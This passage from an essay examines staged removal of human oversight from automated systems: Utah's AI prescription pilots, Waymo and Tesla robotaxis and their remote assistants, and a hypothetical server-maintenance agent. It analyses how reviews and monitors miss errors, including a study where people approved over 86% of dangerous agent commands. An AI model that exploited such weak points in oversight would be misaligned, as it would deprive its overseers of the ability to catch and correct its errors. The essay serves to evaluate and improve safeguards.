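These are the best possible results, and they assume that physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double.

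Nolla can also move on without a perfect record. An AI that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement in a test of 100 cases. The requirement of no serious adverse events is also weaker than it may seem. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm among 500 patients. The true rate is presumably much lower for acne creams, so the pilot's numbers may be adequate for acne, but the same numbers would be a poor model for blood thinners.

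Physicians can also agree with an AI when both are wrong. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports early results from Doctronic, an earlier Utah pilot for prescription renewals. Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, and the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review. The same AI would therefore fail or pass a 95% requirement, depending on which figure the state used. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the AI and the physicians share.

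The last stage could take a long time to reveal a rare problem. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of which is harmful each month. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including that one, so on average the first discovery would take ten months, which is most of the pilot. Patients would probably report the problem sooner, so detection would depend partly on them.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to give data to state-vetted auditors, who can validate the company's own statistics. Outside auditors have less reason than the company to overlook a disagreement.

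### Robotaxis without anybody at the wheel

Robotaxi companies have removed human supervisors from a much more dangerous job. Waymo tested its cars around Phoenix for years with trained operators at the wheel, then opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020. That month it published data on 6.1 million miles of driving there, of which only 65,000 were driverless.

When an operator had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. It counted 18 real contacts with other vehicles, people or objects and another 29 that occurred only in simulation, so a record of real contacts alone would have left out most of the total. The simulation depends on Waymo's assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, but it is a serious attempt to measure what the operators contributed. Waymo now also has the 271.3 million driverless miles mentioned earlier,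 so it no longer needs to infer as much from supervised driving.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In September 2026 it began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over in the usual way. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit doesn't assess how well the car drives.

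Much of the evidence Tesla publishes comes from FSD Supervised, the version for private cars, where the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) disputes the company's claim that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

As with the command checker, the record leaves out the crashes that people prevented, and drivers also choose when to switch the software on. Supervised miles still provide some evidence about driverless cars, because they expose the software to a huge variety of roads and each takeover may record a failure. Tesla could publish a takeover analysis like Waymo's, from which outsiders would learn much more than from the number of crashes per mile.

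Changes in where people use FSD make the crash figures even harder to interpret. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which airbags deployed while a Tesla driver-assistance system was in use rose by 186% off highways, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. This could mean that the software got worse, that people used it in harder places, or that drivers trusted it more and paid less attention.

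Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from such crashes.

The driverless record is still small. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. That total is a bit misleading because it combines driverless service with tests that had a driver. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. Calculating a crash rate for either role would require the miles driven in that role.

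### The people who remain on call

Driverless robotaxis still rely on people. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls current services a hybrid of computer and human, because remote assistants help when the car meets something it can't handle, such as a traffic light whose colour it can't identify reliably. Koopman thinks general robotaxi service isn't currently viable without these assistants.

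For this to be safe, the car has to detect when it needs help and request it. The assistant has to understand the situation and what led up to it, and have enough time and control to resolve it. The assistant also has to avoid mistakes, because the car often can't correct them. For example, if the assistant says a red light is green, the car will probably drive through it.

Knowing when to ask for help may be the hardest of these. Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unusual situations, as the chat filters were when they judged agents' actions. A car that is overconfident when it is wrong doesn't call for help, so a low number of calls could mean either that the car is doing well or that it is failing to detect its mistakes.

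Remote staff can also cause crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla report to NHTSA about a collision classed as involving a remote operator. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest filings and questions whether the cars are as autonomous as Tesla claims.

A driverless mile may therefore still be partly supervised. If a company earns a good record with one assistant for every ten cars, then moves to one for every 50, the old record doesn't cover the new arrangement, even though the cars and software are the same. Averages can also hide a staff shortage. If a power cut makes 1,000 cars ask for help at once, and 20 assistants need two minutes for each, helping them all takes 100 minutes. The server company would face the same problem if one faulty update triggered human review for all its agents on the same morning.

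### Who bears the risk?

Even a carefully planned staged withdrawal puts people at risk, because at some point the company lets the system act without prior review to find out whether that is safe. If 1% of Nolla's prescriptions were harmful, about five of the 500 patients in the second stage would receive a harmful one before any physician had looked at it.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in designs like Utah's. The state's medical licensing board wants to end the Doctronic pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. State officials replied that they can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks, and Doctronic's founders wrote that "the status quo is the biggest risk".

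The founders have a point, since patients who can't get a prescription renewed may also be harmed. Permanent review can fail too. In Anthropic's August study, people approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If reviewers are that inattentive, the public faces nearly the same errors with them as without them, but everybody feels safer.

But this reply depends on how good the reviewers are. A physician who reads ten acne cases a day may be much more careful than a programmer facing the fiftieth permission prompt, and someone should measure that before concluding that the physician adds nothing. If the reviewers turn out to be poor, the company could give them fewer, more important cases instead of removing them.

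The objection is strongest when a company has skipped the safer steps. Silent running and planted commands put nobody at extra risk, so a company that hasn't used them can't claim it had to experiment on the public to learn how well its safeguard works.

It also matters who agreed to take part. Nolla's patients give informed consent and can message a physician, and the Utah agreement forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service. A pedestrian crossing in front of a Cybercab hasn't agreed to anything. The server company's customers are in a similar position, because they probably don't know that an agent maintains the servers holding their data. The company should therefore run its first unsupervised trials on servers that hold only its own files.
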